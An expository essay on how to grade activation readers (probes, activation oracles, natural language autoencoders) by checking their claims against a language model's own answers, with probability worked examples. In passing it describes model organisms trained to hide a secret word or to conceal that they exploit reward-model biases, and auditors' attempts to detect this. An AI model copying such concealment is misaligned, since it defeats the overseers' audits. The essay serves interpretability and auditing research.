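# Using a Model's Own Behavior to Grade Activation Readers

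## What activation readers are and why they are hard to grade

A large language model turns input text into output text by doing arithmetic on long lists of numbers. An activation reader is a system, usually a second language model, that takes some of those numbers and describes in words what they contain. Researchers build readers because a model's written output does not always reveal what the model has worked out. An auditor may want to know whether a model has recognized a safety test, or whether it is using a fact that its training taught it to conceal, and asking the model may not be enough. But the reader returns a fluent English sentence, and someone has to decide whether that sentence is true of the model. One way is to use the model's answers to establish what it knows, then check whether the reader reports it.

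### Layers, token positions and activations

A model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, an ordered list of numbers that often runs to several thousand. It then passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024), in *SelfIE*, write out the arithmetic for the transformer, the standard design of current language models. If h(ℓ−1) stands for the vectors that leave one layer, the next layer makes two additions to them:

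m = h(ℓ−1) + attention(h(ℓ−1))

h(ℓ) = m + MLP(m)

The attention step moves information between token positions. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) is a small neural network that works on each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into probabilities for the next token.

An activation is the vector a model computes at one layer and one token position. A 36-layer model produces 3,600 activations on a 100-token prompt, so anyone using a reader has to choose which ones to give it. This choice of layer and positions is called the tap, and the model that supplies the activations is called the target model.

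Every layer adds to the vectors, so an activation comes to hold much more than the token at its position. In *Patchscopes*, Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024) decoded the activations at the last token of "Alexander the Great", layer by layer. The decoded text described Great Britain at first, then the Great Depression, and Alexander only at later layers.

An activation can also carry something the text never mentions. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes an experiment in which Lindsey and colleagues asked Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The question doesn't include the word "Texas", but they found an internal feature for Texas active before the model produced "Austin". When they replaced that feature with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

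### Reading with little or no training

The simplest tool is the linear probe, a classifier that predicts one property from activations. The experimenter collects activations from texts where that property is already known, such as positive or negative sentiment, and fits one weight to each number in the vector. The probe can then score any new activation. A probe can compute very little on its own, so if it predicts well on new texts, the activations probably contained the information in a simple form. But the experimenter must choose the property and label examples in advance, and the probe outputs only a score, while an auditor might want a sentence.

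Patchscopes and SelfIE need no labelled examples. Both start from the fact that a language model can already repeat or summarize a message in its prompt, and both put an activation where the message would be. In Patchscopes the procedure runs as follows:

1. Run the target model on the text of interest and copy out one activation.
2. Transform the activation if necessary. This matters mostly when a different model will do the reading, because the vectors of two models do not line up.
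3. Start a second run on another prompt, such as "Tell me facts about X", and carry it forward to a chosen layer.
4. Overwrite the vector at X with the copied activation and let the run continue.

The second run has no access to the original text, so anything specific to that text has to come from the vector. But the output may contain more than the vector did, because the layers after the patch can add information, as Ghandeharioun and colleagues point out. Suppose someone patches an activation for France into the prompt "The capital of X is" and the model continues with "Paris". The activation may have contained the capital, or it may have contained only France and the later layers supplied "Paris".

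In SelfIE, Chen and colleagues prompt the model with a placeholder followed by a request to repeat or summarize the message, and replace the placeholder with the activation. They ran into a related difficulty, which was that the model kept writing after it had covered the activation's content. If the output is "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction", the activation may have contained that whole statement or only Mount Everest. They therefore give each output word a relevancy score, which is the word's probability with the activation inserted minus its probability without it. A word that the model would have written anyway scores near zero.

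They also compared SelfIE with probes on scenes from TextWorld, a generator of text-based games. The task was to recover the state of an object in the scene. SelfIE recovered 60 to 80 percent of this information, about as well as a linear probe trained on 100 labelled examples.

### Readers trained for the job

Language models do not normally take activations from the middle of a network as input, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, gives this as the reason for training a reader. Pan and colleagues introduced the training method, called LatentQA, in 2024. The experimenter gives the target model a control prompt that assigns it a trait or task, such as talking like a pirate, and saves its activations while it processes the conversation. An off-the-shelf language model writes questions and answers about the control prompt. The reader then learns to produce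 each answer from the activations and the question.

In one training item, the prompt instructs the assistant to construct a logical paradox about quantum mechanics. The question is how the assistant engages the user, and the correct answer mentions paradoxes and quantum mechanics. The answer key comes from the text of the prompt, and nobody examined the activation to determine what it meant.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, extended LatentQA to about a million training examples of three kinds: questions about system prompts, yes/no classification questions, and an exercise in predicting the words before or after the tap. Their readers, the oracles of the title, take a prompt that names the layer, holds one placeholder for each activation, and ends with a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" At each placeholder, early in the oracle's own layers,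 the program adds the target model's activation v to the vector h already there:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

The formula keeps the direction of v and rescales its length to match that of h, so activations from different layers end up a similar size. The oracle then answers in words.

The natural language autoencoder, or NLA, takes no question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build it from two modified copies of the target model. The first, the verbalizer, receives an activation and writes a description of four or five short passages. The second, the reconstructor, receives only the description and produces a vector. Training pushes the two together to make that vector as close as possible to the original, and the usual score is the fraction of variance explained:

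FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h is the original activation, ĥ is its reconstruction, and h̄ is the mean of all activations. A system that always guesses the mean scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1.

Both copies first learn from summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote of the text leading up to each activation, which gives an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning then raises the FVE to between 0.6 and 0.8, while a penalty keeps the verbalizer's writing close to how it started.

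In one example, the target model reads the first line of a couplet, which ends in "grab it". The verbalizer's description at the line break already mentions a rabbit, and the model then completes the rhyme with "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the description to one about a mouse, rebuilt vectors from both versions, and steered the target model with the difference. The rhyme changed as intended about half the time.

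Whether a reader accepts questions affects how it can be graded. A tester can ask an oracle whether the target model knows something, and the oracle may deny it, either by stating that the model lacks the knowledge or by giving a wrong answer. An autoencoder mostly leaves things out, and omissions are harder to score because a few short passages can't mention everything.

### Nobody has the answer key

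Activation readers are hard to grade because no one can look at the several thousand numbers in an activation and see what they mean, the way people can look at a photograph to check its label. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the public announcement of the method, acknowledges that "we can't directly check whether an explanation is accurate."

Plausibility is a poor substitute because a capable reader can produce a plausible statement in several ways. In a blog post on the oracles, Anthropic describes a target model that has registered various details about a user but never combined them. An oracle trained to predict demographics might combine them itself and report that the model believes the user is Irish. Even if the user is Irish, the model may not have formed that belief.

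Researchers have therefore graded readers against four things they can observe: the input text, reconstruction of the activation, planted knowledge and the target model's behavior.

The easiest way to grade a reader is to check its claims against the input text, which the experimenter already has. This does catch errors. One autoencoder description, for example, wrongly listed the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" as part of the context, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the theme of a text hold up more often than claims about specific details. But a reader can do well through text inversion, which means recovering the words near the tap and answering from those, and the experimenter already had those words. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) calls this the usual objection to readers of this kind. *Do Activation Verbalization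 Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) found that a model given the text but no activations could match the readers on several established tests. The text also cannot confirm or refute claims that go beyond it, such as "the model is thinking of Texas".

### Reconstruction and faithfulness

Reconstruction needs no labels, applies to any activation, and compares the description with the activation itself. But Šekrst and Geld argue that it doesn't test whether the description is correct, because a description can contain enough information to identify an activation and still describe it wrongly.

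An explanation might have two clauses, one saying that the state fires on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and another saying that the state is the model deciding to soften bad news. The first clause identifies the activation, and the second makes a claim about what it does. If the reconstructor gets everything it needs from the first clause, the rebuilt vector is just as good when the second is deleted. Replacing the second clause with a falsehood, such as that the model is estimating somebody's social class, changes the score only as far as the new words happen to shift the vector. Reconstruction therefore doesn't test whether the second clause is true. The Dallas experiment did test its claim that the feature stood for Texas, because swapping the feature should not have produced "Sacramento" if the claim were false.

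That is a limiting case. In a real autoencoder the characterizing words usually have some effect, and the edits from "rabbit" to "mouse" show that changing them can change what the target model does. Šekrst and Geld accept this. They reply that words raise the reconstruction score by moving the vector to the right region, whether or not what they assert is true, and that the evidence tying the words to behavior came from a separate intervention, the steering experiment. They seem right about the score. They also propose a remedy, which is to edit a characterizing clause, rebuild the vector, steer with the difference, and see whether the target model behaves as the clause implies.

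Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in the objective forces a description to be readable, or even to bear any semantic relation to the activation. In some early runs without the warm start, the descriptions became garbled while the FVE rose. They also acknowledge that the verbalizer could in principle make inferences beyond what the activation encodes. When they deleted individual claims from descriptions, deleting a true claim hurt reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the effect was noisy enough that they call the reconstructor only a weak check on any single claim. The experiment tested only claims about the input text, not claims about the model's thinking. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat through training even as reconstruction improved.

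They advise reading descriptions for recurring themes and corroborating anything important by other means. Šekrst and Geld object that those other means are missing in the cases that motivate the tool. An auditor who suspects a production model of hiding an objective has no independent record of that objective to consult.

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested a version of the argument on one released autoencoder, using its reconstructor to judge which of two accounts fitted an activation better. The true account scored higher than accounts taken from other conversations in all 320 comparisons. Against fluent rivals that differed from it by a single false claim, it scored higher 60.2 percent of the time, about one and a half standard errors above the 50 percent expected from guessing (the standard error was 6.7 points). The experiment is small,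 with a sample size of 35 for this second result, and it assumes that the verbalizer's own explanation is the true account. The rivals were also false only about the conversation, and such claims are the easiest to check. Still, the gap between the two results is consistent with the argument, and an audit of a smaller system in *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) also found wording that was grounded in the activation but false of the text.

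More training does not reliably close the gap either. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tracked several measures of usefulness while training autoencoders on Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Every measure improved over the first 100 iterations. After that, the descriptions got worse at revealing the technique behind a mathematical answer and the historical period of a book, even though the reconstruction reward kept rising. A better reconstruction score therefore does not by itself show that a reader has become more informative about what an auditor cares about.

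### Planted knowledge and behavior

The third yardstick is a known answer trained into the model. Karvonen and colleagues used the Taboo models, 20 copies of a model that were each fine-tuned to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The prompt does not contain the word, so a reader cannot copy it from there. Their oracle named the secret word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier interpretability method.

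Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a more elaborate case, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained on documents about a fictitious Oxford study of biases in reward models (the systems that score a model's answers during training). Further training taught it to exploit those biases and hide that it was doing so. Anthropic reports that automated auditors with an autoencoder but no access to the training data found the underlying motive in 12 to 15 percent of attempts, and that auditors without an autoencoder found it in less than 3 percent.

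Planting gives the experimenter a known target, but the activations at the tap may not contain what the experimenter taught the model. The autoencoders in that audit mentioned reward models when the tap was just before the middle of the network. Autoencoders trained at a tap two-thirds of the way through did not, though they often mentioned specific biases. Narrow fine-tuning may also leave traces that are unusually easy to read. Karvonen and colleagues tried to reduce this risk by using Taboo models whose training data was 90 percent ordinary chat. A planted secret is also at best a stand-in for the things a production model learned that nobody intended to teach it.

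The fourth yardstick is the target model's behavior. The tester finds out what the model does, then compares the reader's statement with it. Bazzani and Mossing showed Qwen3-8B runs of 31 multiple-choice questions. In each run, a black square marked the correct option in the first 30 questions and a wrong option in the last. Whenever the model got the last question wrong, they removed the misleading mark and asked again. If the answer changed, the mark had influenced it. A separate language model then judged, from the autoencoder's description alone, whether the mark had influenced the answer.

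An earlier version of this test, by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, checked only whether the descriptions correctly reported that the marks pointed to right or wrong answers, which is a fact about the text rather than the model. The only way to find out what the model would have answered without the mark was to run the model again.

A model's behavior can be used to test readers on knowledge the model acquired in the ordinary way, rather than knowledge planted in it. Behavior does not show where in the network that knowledge sits. Anyone could also learn the same facts by questioning the model, so a reader that reports them gives an auditor no new information. But the facts are useful for grading because the same questioning gives the tester the answer beforehand.

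The simplest version of the method uses one question. Suppose a tester asks a model who wrote *Middlemarch*, and the model answers "George Eliot". The tester takes activations from the last few tokens of the question, before the answer begins, passes them to an oracle and asks whether the model knows who wrote the novel. The oracle answers that it does not. This appears to contradict the model's own answer, though not the text of the question, which doesn't contain Eliot's name. The tester then has to explain the disagreement.

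## What a disagreement between reader and behavior can show

When the oracle denies that the model knows who wrote *Middlemarch*, it is tempting to conclude that the oracle missed something. That conclusion rests on four premises:

1. The model's answer really demonstrates that it knows who wrote *Middlemarch*.
2. That knowledge is present in the activations at the tap.
3. The tester asked the oracle about the same thing that the question to the model tested.
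4. The oracle's words amount to a denial.

If all four hold, the oracle failed to report a fact that was available to it, which is a reader gap. If any one is false, the disagreement needs another explanation, and the oracle may not have made a mistake.

### How each premise can fail

The model may say correctly that George Eliot wrote *Middlemarch* only because it has learned that "George Eliot" is a good answer to questions about novels of English provincial life. It would then give the same answer for *Cranford*, which Elizabeth Gaskell wrote. In that case, the oracle is right that the model doesn't know who wrote *Middlemarch*. Concluding from the correct answer that the model does know would mean inferring an underlying capacity from success on one test, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns against.

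Now suppose the model can name the author, but the tester took activations from the wrong layer or position. Eliot's name may appear only at a later layer, or only at the position where the answer begins, in which case the oracle never received it and cannot report it. This is neither a reader gap nor a model gap, and the remedy is to take activations from a different layer or position.

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* distinguishes a "storage gap", where the activation lacks the content, from a "readout gap", where the activation has the content but the reader doesn't convey it, and reports examples of both. With a released autoencoder for Qwen-2.5-7B, probes recovered specific facts from the activations about a third as accurately as they recovered the general topic. The paper concludes that the specifics missing from the descriptions were largely absent from the activations. An artificial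 marketplace scenario showed a readout gap. Details that were 55 to 72 percent decodable from the activations appeared correctly in the descriptions only 15 to 26 percent of the time.

The question put to the oracle can also differ from the one the behavioral test answered. Suppose the model, asked who wrote *Middlemarch*, answers "George Eliot", which was the pen name of Mary Ann Evans. If the tester asks the oracle whether the model knows the author's real name, "no" is consistent with the model's answer. The mismatch is subtler if the tester asks whether the model is *thinking about* George Eliot. That question is about what the model is processing now, whereas the behavioral test showed what it can produce on request. A model that knows who wrote *Middlemarch* may not need that information while it answers a question about the book's length.

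Finally, the oracle's answer may be vague but correct, as "a Victorian novelist" is. Similarly, an autoencoder description that mentions only a question about literature leaves out Eliot, but it doesn't say that the model doesn't know her. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He et al., 2026) criticizes existing readers for giving both incomplete and hallucinated descriptions. An incomplete description may be a failure of the reader, but it doesn't contradict the model's answer.

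Even a flat "no" may not mean much, because an oracle choosing between two options may favor whichever it read last. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a precaution in which the experimenters ask an oracle whether the model believes it is in evaluation or in deployment, then ask again with the options reversed. They average the difference between the scores the oracle gives the two words across both orders. If swapping the options turns a "no" about *Middlemarch* into a "yes", the oracle is responding to the order of the options.

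An oracle can print "no" whether it gives that answer a probability of 51 percent or 99 percent, so a tester who records a single "no" as a firm denial may be recording a nearly even split. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation of Language Model* (2026) notes that current oracles lack a confidence estimate an auditor could rely on. The four oracles it examines named a hidden word correctly on 17 to 65 percent of samples.

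Some of these explanations are much easier to rule out than others. Rewording the oracle's question and swapping its options takes seconds, and checking the model's answer takes a few more questions, such as one about *Cranford*. Testing whether the fact was in the activations the oracle read requires separate tools, such as probes, so it makes sense to do that last.

### The four possible outcomes

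A tester who runs many facts through this procedure will get agreements as well as disagreements, and each combination supports a different conclusion.

| | Reader reports the fact | Reader does not report the fact |
|---|---|---|
| **Behavior shows the fact** | The reader is right about the model. This is evidence of reading only if the report came from the activation. | A reader gap, if the four premises hold. An omission is weaker evidence of one than a denial. |
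| **Behavior does not show the fact** | Either the reader's claim is false of the model, or the model has knowledge that its answers do not show. | Consistent with a model gap, in which case the reader is right. Also consistent with knowledge that both the test and the reader missed. |

Agreement between reader and behavior is weak evidence when the subject is a famous novel. An oracle that recovers the title by text inversion can supply the author from its own memory, so its report will be true whether or not the activation encoded Eliot as the author.

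The lower left cell is the hardest to score. Suppose the target model answers "Charlotte Brontë" and the oracle reports that the model knows the author is George Eliot. The wrong answer alone doesn't show that the oracle hallucinated, because the model may represent the right author internally and give the wrong one for some other reason.

If the oracle instead reports that the model takes Brontë to be the author of *Middlemarch*, the report is probably correct, even though Brontë didn't write the book. It counts in the oracle's favor because the tester is grading claims about the model.

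### Why absence is harder to show than presence

The two rows of the table are not equally secure. A correct answer can establish that a model knows something, while a wrong answer is much weaker evidence that it doesn't. A little probability makes the difference plain. Let K be the claim that the model knows who wrote *Middlemarch*. An answer changes the odds of K as follows:

odds of K after = odds of K before × P(answer | K) / P(answer | not K)

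Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model names the author 90 percent of the time if it knows who she is and 1 percent of the time if it doesn't. A correct answer then multiplies the odds of K (that the model knows the author) by 0.9/0.01, or 90. Any other answer multiplies them by 0.1/0.99, or about 0.1.

So far, failure to name Eliot is decent evidence that the model doesn't know the author. But if the model tends to decline questions about authorship, it might name Eliot only 30 percent of the time even when it knows. A correct answer would still multiply the odds that it knows by 30, but any other answer would multiply them by 0.7/0.99, or about 0.7, which is hardly evidence at all.

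A tester may learn little more from twenty refusals than from one, because a habit of declining affects every question in the same way. Correct answers to differently worded questions do add up, because lucky guesses rarely repeat. But a correct answer is strong evidence only if guessing is hard. With four options, a model that knows nothing is right a quarter of the time, and a correct answer multiplies the odds that the model knows the answer by only 3.6.

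Models often fail tasks for incidental reasons rather than from ignorance. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) uses the term "auxiliary oversight" for the mistake of assuming that failure on a task always shows a lack of competence. Answer format is one incidental cause of failure. *Agentic Large Language Models* notes that a model that cannot reply in the format a test requires may still show the competence in the probabilities it assigns to different completions. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) describe a small model that answered "yes" to all 1,200 of their logic questions, while a probe on its activations separated valid conclusions from invalid ones almost perfectly.

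In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin (2024) define a model as having a capability exactly when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". A failure therefore counts against the capability only if there is some reason to think the model was trying, and a wrong answer alone doesn't provide one.

Behavior is therefore better suited to measuring a reader's recall than its precision. A tester can collect facts the model clearly knows and count how many the reader reports. But to mark a reader's claim as false, the tester has to show that the model lacks the knowledge, and the model's failure to answer a question correctly isn't enough to show this.

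### Decodable, used, stated and reportable

Much of the confusion here comes from the word "know", which covers at least four things that a tester would measure in different ways.

Information is decodable from an activation if some procedure, such as a linear probe, can recover it. The model uses information if changing that information inside the model changes its output. The model states information if it puts that information in its output. Information is reportable by a reader if that reader can put it into words when given the activation.

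The *Middlemarch* argument involves all four properties. Because the model stated a fact, we infer that it used the fact, assume that the fact was decodable at the tap, and fault the oracle for not reporting it. Any of these steps can fail, because a fact can have some of these properties without the others.

In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) trained their own versions of the Taboo models, which give clues to a secret word such as "leaf". The models rarely wrote the word, yet an oracle trained on the original, untouched model named it in 93 percent of cases when it read the activations behind a clue. The word was in use and reportable even when the models did not state it.

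Bersia and Gaintseva also trained probes to identify the secret word, and the probes were nearly perfect even on prompts unrelated to the word. They caution that this accuracy doesn't show that the models were using the word on those prompts. The probes were trained on other examples from the same fine-tuned models, so they may have detected a lasting effect of each model's training.

Information that can be decoded from an activation isn't necessarily reportable either. Denamganaï cites an experiment by Chalnev in which a decoder described activations in words. The descriptions were enough to pick out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7 percent of the time. But linear probes classified the same activations better than the decoder did, which suggests that a description can identify an activation and still leave out some of what it contains.

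Researchers also disagree about where "know" belongs on this list. Villuri and colleagues define a model as knowing something to the degree that a linear observer can predict it from the activations, and as expressing it to the degree that the model's answer reveals it. By that definition, their always-"yes" model knows a great deal about logic, though a behavioral tester would have recorded no knowledge. If a reader outputs "the model knows this is valid", it would be right by Villuri's definition but unverified by the behavioral test, so the tester needs to choose a standard before scoring.

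### What it takes to represent a fact

Philosophers have tried to say when an activation represents something rather than merely correlating with it. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three criteria, which she calls Information, Use and Misrepresentation.

The Information criterion requires the activations to carry information about a property, such as a novel's author. Harding measures this by mutual information, which is how much an activation reduces uncertainty about the property:

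I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

Here Z is the author, h is the activation, H(Z) is the uncertainty about the author before seeing the activation, and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains afterward. A probe's average prediction error, measured as cross-entropy, can't fall below H(Z | h). If the error is below H(Z), the activation must therefore contain information about the author.

Harding points out that a single activation carries no information on its own, because a message is informative only relative to a way of decoding it. To apply the criterion to *Middlemarch*, a tester needs activations from questions about many novels by many authors.

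The problem with this example is that a novel's title determines its author. A probe trained on activations from ten questions about *Middlemarch*, all labelled "Eliot", can label an eleventh correctly just by detecting the title, even if the target model has never encountered Eliot's name. This makes the Information criterion too easy to satisfy. A better test would train the probe on questions about *Adam Bede* and *Silas Marner*, also by Eliot, and try it on *Middlemarch*. Success would suggest that the activations for her novels share something, though it might still be the provincial setting rather than the author.

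The Use criterion is stricter. The tester edits the activation so that every plausible probe predicts the author with less confidence, while probes for other properties give nearly the same results. If the model's answer gets worse, the model was using the information about the author. The edit has to preserve other information, such as the title. If it erased the title too, the answer would get worse simply because the model could no longer tell which novel the question was about.

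To misrepresent the author, an activation must be able, at least in principle, to represent the wrong one. Harding distinguishes misrepresentation from having no representation of the author at all. Suppose the model answers "Charlotte Brontë" when the correct answer is Eliot. If its activations carry information about authorship and the later layers interpret this one as pointing to Brontë, then editing it toward Eliot should improve the answer. A tester should accept the report "the model thinks Brontë wrote it" if the model misrepresents the author, and "the model has no idea" if it represents no author.

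*Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects one of these criteria, the misrepresentation requirement, arguing partly that a mostly inaccurate representation can still support success at a task. It also objects that Harding ties representation to a particular task, which makes the resulting claims less general. The second objection seems less serious for grading readers, since the tester already has a task in mind, but it does limit what the tester may conclude. Showing that a model uses Eliot's authorship to answer "Who wrote *Middlemarch*?" doesn't show that it uses the same information when someone asks it to recommend a novel by a woman.

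Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, are after something more demanding, an internal marking of sentences as true or false that works like belief. They give four requirements, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- Accuracy: the marking should be right about settled matters, so it should mark "George Eliot wrote *Middlemarch*" as true.
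- Coherence: it should mark "George Eliot did not write *Middlemarch*" as false, and should treat "*Middlemarch* was written by George Eliot" like the original sentence.
- Uniformity: the same method of decoding should work for capital cities and arithmetic as well as for novels.
- Use: the model should rely on the marking to decide what to output, so that flipping it damages the model's answers.

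Coherence is harder to achieve than it sounds. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein tested a probing method that had identified true statements with over 80 percent accuracy. When they added negated sentences to the data, its accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 percent.

They also doubt that anyone can find stable beliefs in a language model from behavior alone. Researchers can elicit a person's beliefs by offering bets, but this doesn't work for a model because it can't collect winnings. Even if they are right, I think the *Middlemarch* argument requires only that the model has the information and uses it in answering, which is weaker than having a belief. Consistent answers to direct, reversed and negated questions are reasonable evidence of that. Those answers can't show that the information was in use *at the tap*, however. Testing that part of Harding's Use criterion requires examining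 the model's internals.

### Is behavior the wrong standard?

An auditor might object that activation readers are meant to reveal what a model's behavior doesn't show, so grading them on facts the model will readily state, such as who wrote *Middlemarch*, tests them in the cases where they are useless.

The usual reply is that we shouldn't trust a reader on facts we can't check if it fails on facts we can. Catching a false report requires a record that doesn't depend on the report. Šekrst and Geld describe a psychology experiment by Johansson and colleagues, who asked people to choose the more attractive of two faces and then secretly swapped the photographs. Many participants then explained why they had chosen the face they had rejected. Their explanations sounded fine, and the experimenters could tell the explanations were wrong only because the original choices had been recorded. A model's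 answers give the tester a similar record.

The reply is strongest when a reader reports nothing. Šekrst and Geld worry that a regulator will clear a model on that basis. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a model has some hidden knowledge, and uses a reader that detects 40 percent of the knowledge models have and wrongly reports 5 percent of the knowledge they lack. If the reader reports nothing, the odds that the model has the knowledge become 0.6/0.95, so the probability falls only to about 39 percent. With 95 percent recall, it would fall to 5 percent. Poor recall on checkable facts is therefore a good reason not to be reassured when a reader reports nothing.

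But this calculation assumes that recall on hidden knowledge matches recall on the facts in the test, and it may not. Herrmann and Levinstein raise the same problem for probes. Testing requires settled claims, and the true ones tend to be easy to verify online, so a probe may have learned to detect ease of verification instead of truth. A reader that does well on famous novels may likewise work only on famous things. High uniformity across subjects would justify extending the result to new ones. The evidence Herrmann and Levinstein cite weakly suggests that uniformity is low, since Marks and Tegmark found that the direction representing truth seemed to differ even between positive and negative statements about cities.

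A reader that can't name the author of a novel might still detect that a model suspects it is being tested, because broad themes are often easier to read than specific facts. Low recall on literary trivia therefore removes one reason to trust the reader, but it doesn't show that the reader will fail at the auditor's task.

Concealment itself may also make a fact harder to read. In Bersia and Gaintseva's experiment, the oracle did worse on models that had learned to refuse requests for the secret word than on models that gave clues. If that pattern holds elsewhere, a test built from facts that a model gives freely will overestimate how well a reader does on facts the model withholds.

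## Building a set of facts the model demonstrably knows

Before a tester can fault a reader for missing a fact, they have to show that the target model knows it. One correct answer about *Middlemarch* is not enough. The tester therefore starts with far more facts than they need, questions the model about each one many times, and keeps the facts it gets right almost every time. They also need a set of facts the model cannot know, because otherwise a reader that marked every fact as known would get a perfect score.

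### Testing each candidate

The easiest facts to handle are triples, which consist of a subject, a relation and an object, as in (*Middlemarch*, author, George Eliot). One relation supplies hundreds of questions with the same form, and the answers are short enough for a program to check. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) used 12 relations from EntityQuestions, a public collection of questions made from Wikidata entries.

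A good candidate fact has one settled answer and many plausible wrong ones. Its subject shouldn't give the answer away, as the name Mohammad Aziz might if the question is which country he comes from. The facts should range from famous to obscure, since an activation reader may do well only on the famous ones.

The tester then asks about each fact in different words. *Illusions of Confidence?* (2026) includes suitable instructions for writing paraphrases. Every version must be true under the same conditions, and none may add a sub-question. The expected answer must also keep the same form. If it changed from "George Eliot" to "Mary Ann Evans", the tester would be measuring whether the model knows Eliot's real name. A paraphrase that keeps the same answer can still give it away. A model could answer "Which novelist, born Mary Ann Evans, wrote *Middlemarch*?" from the birth name without knowing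 anything about the novel.

Rewording a question is worthwhile because models sometimes answer the original correctly and then get an equivalent paraphrase wrong. According to *Hallucination-R1* (2026), which focuses on this failure, such a model may well have the fact but fail to answer consistently. A tester shouldn't count such a fact as either known or absent.

The tester should also vary the format, by leaving the question open, offering four novelists to choose from, or asking whether Eliot wrote the book. Half of the yes/no questions should have "no" as the correct answer. Otherwise, a model that always answers "yes", like the one Villuri and colleagues found, will look well informed. In multiple-choice questions, the tester should vary the position of the correct option.

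The last source of variation is random sampling. Under greedy decoding, a program always picks the model's most probable next token, so the same prompt normally produces the same answer. Under sampling, it draws tokens at random according to their probabilities, and a setting called the temperature controls how often less probable tokens come up.

For each question, Gekhman and colleagues wrote ten prompts, each beginning with four randomly chosen example questions and answers about the same relation. They collected one greedy answer and 16 sampled answers per prompt, at a sampling temperature of 0.5, for a total of 170 answers per question. They tested PaLM 2-S, a base model not trained to follow instructions, so the examples were needed to establish the answer format. The wording of the question never changed, so their test measures how well an answer holds up when the examples change.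 Anyone who reuses the test should add paraphrases of the question.

Building the set also requires a rule for what counts as a correct answer. Gekhman and colleagues required an exact match, which is simple but rejects harmless variants. Karvonen and colleagues searched for the right answer anywhere in the response and accepted a short list of equivalents, such as "ice hockey" for "hockey". But a string search can accept wrong answers. Li and colleagues traced one apparent success by a reader to a correct answer that appeared inside a longer, unrelated word. Checking a few dozen passes and failures by hand will catch most wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected answers.

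### Setting a threshold

Suppose the tester runs ten trials on each fact and accepts the fact if the model gets at least nine right. If the model merely guesses, with the same chance p of being right each time and no connection between one guess and the next, its chance of passing is

P(pass) = 10p⁹(1 − p) + p¹⁰

The chance of exactly nine correct answers is 10p⁹(1 − p), and the chance of ten is p¹⁰. On yes/no questions p is 1/2, so the chance of passing is 11/1,024, or about 1.1 percent. With four options p is 1/4, and the chance falls to 31/1,048,576, or about 0.003 percent.

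A threshold also has to accept facts the model does know. The table compares three thresholds for the two kinds of guesser and for a model that knows the fact but answers incorrectly on one trial in twenty.

| Correct answers required | Guesser, yes/no | Guesser, four options | Model that is right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 8 of 10 | 5.5% | 0.04% | 98.8% |
| At least 9 of 10 | 1.1% | 0.003% | 91.4% |
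| All 10 | 0.1% | 0.0001% | 59.9% |

Requiring ten correct answers out of ten excludes 40 percent of the facts that this fairly reliable model knows. Nine seems like a reasonable compromise, and eight would be enough for questions with four options.

Whether 1.1 percent is low enough depends on how many of the candidates the model knows. If it knows 300 of 1,000 yes/no items and guesses at the other 700, about 274 known facts pass, along with seven or eight lucky guesses, so nearly all of the accepted facts are ones the model knows. If the items are so obscure that the model knows only 20 of them, about 18 known facts pass, along with ten or eleven lucky guesses. More than a third of the accepted set would then be facts the model doesn't know, and a reader would lose marks for correctly reporting nothing about them.

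The formula assumes that the trials are independent, which they usually aren't. A model that doesn't know who wrote a novel may still give the same name every time. In the extreme case, ten trials amount to a single guess, and the model passes whenever that guess is right. It would then pass half of the yes/no items, rather than the 1.1 percent the formula predicts. It would pass a quarter of the four-option items rather than 0.003 percent, which is more than 8,000 times the predicted rate.

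Models can give the same wrong answer repeatedly, which *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls a self-consistent error. After each wrong greedy answer, the experimenters sampled 15 more answers at a temperature of 0.5, and they called the error self-consistent if all 15 meant the same as the original. A model can repeat a lucky correct answer just as consistently.

Real cases fall between full independence and pure repetition. *Estimating the Self-Consistency of LLMs* (2025) suggests describing the dependence between calls to a model with an intraclass correlation, ρ, which is 0 when the trials are unrelated and 1 when they all come out alike. In the standard correction from survey statistics, n correlated trials carry as much information as

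n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. At a ρ of 0.1, ten trials are worth about five, and at 0.5 they are worth fewer than two. The correction describes the precision of an average, so it is only a rough guide to how often a guesser will pass.

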